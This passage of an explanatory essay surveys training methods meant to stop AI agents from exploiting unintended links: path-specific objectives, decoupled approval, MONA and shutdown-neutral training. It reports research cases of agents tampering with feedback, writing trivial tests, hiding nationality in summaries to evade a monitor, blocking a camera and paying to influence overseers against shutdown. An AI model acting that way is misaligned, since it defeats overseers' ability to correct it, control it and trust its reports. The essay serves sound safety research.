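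In the discussion of that post, one of the paper's researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The researchers also revised their blog post and acknowledged that it had overstated some implications. One of them still defended the main point, arguing that if a capable model's few errors are mostly variance, separate copies of it will at least not all pursue the same wrong goal. This would make a coordinated plan by many copies less likely, provided they don't share what they find. But some agents in AISI's tests reused what an earlier agent had left online, and a link that agents find only occasionally can spread this way.

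Critics also doubt that inconsistency will last, because AI companies are working hard to build agents that can stay on a long task. The researcher replied that companies are trying to reduce total error, not the share due to variance. That is a fair defence of the measurement, but it doesn't help anyone counting on inconsistency for safety. If total error falls, agents will fail less often at what they are trying to do, regardless of the mix of remaining errors. Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, on models well behind those of late 2026.

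The paper's researchers say they believe their tasks had no serious flaws in the objective, which is the most important limit on what the paper shows about unintended links. They worry that when developers do train a model on a badly specified objective, most of the error will eventually come from consistent pursuit of that objective, because other sources of error shrink as models improve. A coding agent rewarded only for passing tests has such an objective. The paper therefore gives no reason to expect that agents will use the links rewarded by flawed objectives inconsistently, and the researchers recommend more research on reward hacking.

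An agent doesn't have to use a harmful link every time for it to matter. If each attempt has a 5% chance of using the link, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 60 independent attempts will use it. Developers run popular agents millions of times, so even a much lower rate would produce many cases. Inconsistency offers much more protection when harm requires the same agent to make the same choice repeatedly over a long period than when one success is enough.

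## Training and design changes meant to stop the use of a link

Developers can try to stop an agent from using a link even when it is able to. If changing one thing stops the agent without otherwise making it less capable, that is evidence about why it was using the link, and it shows that capability alone does not determine what an agent will do. Zhong and colleagues hid the tests or made them read-only, which changed the first two conditions for exploiting a link, its existence and the agent's information about it. Most training methods target the other two by making the link useless for what the agent pursues or by giving the agent a value that outweighs the link's advantage.

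### Leaving a path out of the score

The redesigned recommender, which earned reward for clicks predicted from the user's original preferences, is one case of a more general method. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, designers first choose a variable Z that the agent should not use as a means. A good candidate is something like a person's political beliefs, which designers can't easily write a reward for and which deliberate influence could easily harm. They then score each action a by

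expected return after a, with Z set to the values it would take under a default action.

In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can get past only by pushing them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. The path-specific score is calculated as if the person were still on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. The agent still responds to where the person is, and takes the short way if they end up in the river by accident, but it has no reason to move them.

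Developers could score every attempt by the coding agent against an untouched copy of the tests. Editing the tests would then not raise the agent's score, even if it knew how to edit them. But the agent would also get no credit for updating tests that the programmer wanted updated. And it could still write code that passes only by handling the specific test cases, because the score has to depend on the code.

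The paper tested the method in the simulated news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as the protected variable. The program chose which recommenders to copy using a score calculated as if interests had either stayed the same or developed under random recommendations. Across 100 runs, interests drifted more slowly than with ordinary scoring, and accuracy barely fell. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but increased it later.

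The drift continued under every method because these simulated users change even under random recommendations. Removing an incentive therefore makes people safe only if the side effects are harmless, a condition the paper calls stability and considers hard to prove. In its example, the article a user finds most interesting also happens to be a radicalising one. Designers also have to estimate how Z would have developed under the default action. Over several steps, experiments generally can't determine this without further assumptions, so designers need a simulator or a good guess.

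### Asking about one action while taking another

An earlier method protects the feedback process. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents on a supervisor's approval of each action. That approval already takes the action's later consequences into account, so the agent only has to maximise immediate approval.

This does not remove the incentive to tamper with the approval. Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 5 to whatever feedback arrives. The agent then receives 1 for working and 5 for tampering. Decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the agent's policy, carries out one and asks for feedback on the other. If the agent carries out the tampering action with probability p, the average feedback is

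asking about working: 1 + 5p

asking about tampering: 0 + 5p

Working stays ahead of tampering by 1 whatever p is, so training never strengthens tampering. The proof assumes that tampering raises the feedback on every action equally. The guarantee would fail if an agent could change the process to favour one kind of action, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of tampering break this assumption.

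They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agents could move:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
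| Reward that the agent could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so 6% is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval brought tampering down to that level. (This was for the policy-gradient version. The Q-learning version tampered in 12% of episodes.)

Agents trained on approval of their own actions did not seek out the blocks, because their short horizon gave them no reason to create a chance to tamper. They still had a reason to tamper when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples, and they did. The tampering detector was much less effective, because the agent eventually learned to tamper in ways the detector missed. However, the approval in these tests came from a network trained on the true rewards, and few human supervisors would judge actions that well.

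### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply short horizons to language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training works like this:

1. The agent takes an action and receives any immediate reward.
2. An overseer rates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually follows.
3. Training strengthens or weakens the action according to the sum of the two.
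4. No reward from later steps counts towards that action.

MONA trains an agent on each step's immediate reward and the overseer's rating of that step, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses the rewards that arrive later in place of that rating. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but training teaches it only plans in which each step looks good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues model this with a causal influence diagram and prove that the agent has no control incentive over later states or rewards. It does have one over its immediate reward and approval, so it still has a reason to impress the overseer.

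One of their three test environments is similar to the coding example. A version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first step earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9, and the code then earns 1.0 on the easy tests or 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.9 with easy tests and 1.5 with thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA trains the first step using only that step's reward, which is 0.9 in both cases, so it favours neither.

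Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced agents that wrote trivial tests and scored well on them, but did badly on thorough tests the researchers had withheld. MONA agents had lower measured scores but wrote better programs. The researchers had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, because it was already too good at such problems for training to have much visible effect. They think this affected what it explored, so the difference may not be the same size in normal training.

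In another environment, the agent summarised a loan application and then decided on it using only the summary, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The data were biased so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide information about nationality in its summaries, and scored better than was possible without that information. When the researchers swapped the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance collapsed, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

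The monitor probably did not cause the ordinary agent to hide nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still concealed it. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention it before this training.

The last environment was a small grid in which an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. The researchers varied how far ahead the agent looked. An agent that looked one step ahead and received accurate approval pushed in one box, as intended, while agents that looked many steps ahead blocked the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, an agent had to look further ahead to do the task, but they could still find a setting that let it do the task without leading it to block the camera.

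The approval has to be a prediction of later outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based it on what actually happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the agent learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the copy. This restored the link through later outcomes, even though the agent was still trained on one step at a time.

### What short horizons cost and leave open

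An agent trained with MONA will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder until they understood it. MONA would probably never have taught that move. They advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, because developers could still detect and fix the hacks those systems found. They gave this advice before the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents planned a chain of several steps to a passing score. MONA is designed to stop training from rewarding such chains.

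MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the coding environment, an agent could still hard-code the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues argue that overseers can catch such hacks more easily than multi-step ones, provided each step is small enough to judge.

MONA also removes only the incentive created by its own training. The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned myopic training in 2020, partly because a model might still learn to pursue goals over longer periods within a task. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with its own "character" could carry out hacks that training never encouraged. Developers could also accidentally restore the incentive by training many MONA agents and keeping those with the best finished projects. This would select for long-term results, much like the outer loop that taught Krueger and colleagues' myopic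 learners to cooperate.

### Values that outweigh the advantage

Developers can also try to train an agent to object to using a link, rather than making the link useless. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably prevent its shutdown. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has interfered with the shutdown button. Thorstad points out that some natural responses reject this assumption. He gives the example of telling his dog to drop something it has picked up. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. An agent that gave enough weight to such requests could know that preventing shutdown would serve its other goals, and still not prevent it.

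Training on written principles is one way to instil such values. In constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model judges possible replies against a list of principles, and its judgements become a training signal. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a similar judge could supply the approval in MONA. Anthropic has long trained Claude partly on written principles, yet Ghosh found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 often passed tests that contradicted the specification. Adding one sentence that forbade special-casing nearly always prevented this. The general principles evidently did not outweigh the passing score in those runs, but we would need a version of the same model trained without them to tell how much worse it would have been.

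### Making an agent neutral about shutdown

Thornley's proposal changes what the agent prefers. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, but to prefer better results within runs of the same length. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks that had to handle unfamiliar grids, and to a language model.

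Their agents collected coins in a small grid, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. Each agent played the same grid 32 times in a row without remembering its earlier choices. In round i, its reward for a coin of value c was

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where a is how often it had already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the short run in the first two rounds has its third reward multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the short run again, and by 1.11 if it chooses the long one. Since it can't remember its choices, the best it can do is pick a length at random. Dividing by m stops the larger coins in a longer run from making that run more attractive.

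Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality on a scale where 1 means choosing two lengths equally often. On new grids, ordinary agents scored 0 and specially trained agents scored about 0.75. A small Llama language model scored 0.97. In 1,000 new text versions of the task, the ordinary model always delayed shutdown to reach the larger coin, while the neutral model did so in 436.

An agent that picks a length at random is not yet safe to shut down. Thornley's argument is that neutrality, with some further conditions, leads an agent to act as if it could not change its chances of shutdown. Suppose an agent earns 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one, and each is equally likely. By spending 0.5 on influencing its overseer, it can raise the chance of the long run to 0.9. An ordinary agent compares the expected rewards:

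leave the overseer alone: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.0

influence the overseer: 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.3

It therefore influences the overseer. An agent of the kind Thornley wants ignores the change in probabilities and considers only that influencing the overseer would give it 0.5 less in either run, so it leaves the overseer alone.

Cullen and colleagues tried a choice like this on 100 prompts. The ordinary language model influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and the neutral one did so 47% of the time. This is a large drop, but an agent that treated its chances of shutdown as fixed would have scored 0%. A rate so close to 50% suggests that the model had mostly learned to choose at random. A forum post on the work, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, gives better results for other models. Training lowered the average probability of paying to influence shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 for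 a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Influencing shutdown was almost never their most likely choice after training, but a system that samples from its options would still do it about a quarter of the time.

Thorstad objects that this training imposes a high "safety tax". A fully neutral agent would choose the long run only half the time, even if it offered a thousand times as many coins. Cullen and colleagues report that their grid agents were 11% to 18% more "useful" than ordinary ones, but they define usefulness as the share an agent collects of the coins available in the run length it chose. Their language model gave up the larger coin in 564 of 1,000 cases, which is a loss by the ordinary measure of usefulness. They acknowledge the difference and plan to test whether agents that treat shutdown as fixed are useful in the everyday sense. Thorstad also doubts that anyone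 has shown shutdown resistance to be serious enough to justify the loss of usefulness. A developer could reasonably accept that loss in an agent that controls dangerous equipment but not in one that sorts email.

### Changing what a hack teaches

Inoculation prompting changes how a hack generalises but does not stop the model from using it in training. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains, developers rewrite the training prompts to explicitly justify the unwanted behaviour. The model then associates the behaviour with that instruction rather than with ordinary use. In Anthropic's November 2025 study, such a prompt removed most of the other misconduct, but the model still hacked.

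Hacking can also become tied to the instruction. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles in which they could tamper with the program that checked their answers. With an added line in the prompt, the models hacked nearly every time during training. They almost never did when the researchers removed the line for testing. The link was still available and the models had practiced using it, so they did not stop for lack of ability. But the hacking could return if an ordinary request happened to resemble the added line.

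Permission to hack apparently has to come in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents does not inoculate it against the wider misconduct that reward hacking can cause. One of the paper's comparison prompts was a request to hack whenever possible, on the grounds that this would help by revealing weaknesses in the training environments.

### Whether the methods carry over to stronger systems

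Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offers a reason for optimism by proposing narrow AI services instead of one general agent. Each service would have limited time and resources, and developers could divide even the work of improving AI among such services. A service that designs a chip, delivers the design and stops would gain little from controlling next year's electricity supply. The results for MONA and for approval training support part of this argument, since shortening the horizon removed some instrumental behaviour from agents that could still do their tasks.

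Customers pay for agents that can take over a whole project. A developer who uses MONA accepts lower measured performance by design, and a competitor who doesn't use it may have a more attractive product. Limiting an agent's task also doesn't limit the means it might use. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face only had to submit a flag. Drexler's limits on resources would have to hold even if an agent tried to get more.

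A path-specific objective protects only the variables its designers thought of, so an agent can still use any link they overlooked, and a more capable agent is more likely to find one. MONA's main advantage is that it doesn't require a list of links, but the overseer has to be able to judge every step. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the steps might have to be very short for a strongly superhuman agent, and that nobody knows how short.

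Nearly all of this evidence comes from toy environments or from language models far less capable than those of late 2026. Cullen and colleagues suggest that neutrality about shutdown may be easier to instil in advanced agents than human values are, because it is a simple condition and trainers can easily observe how long a run lasted. They intend neutrality as a backstop for agents whose other goals have gone wrong. They acknowledge that if neutrality is as hard to instil as good goals, it is likely to fail in the same agents.
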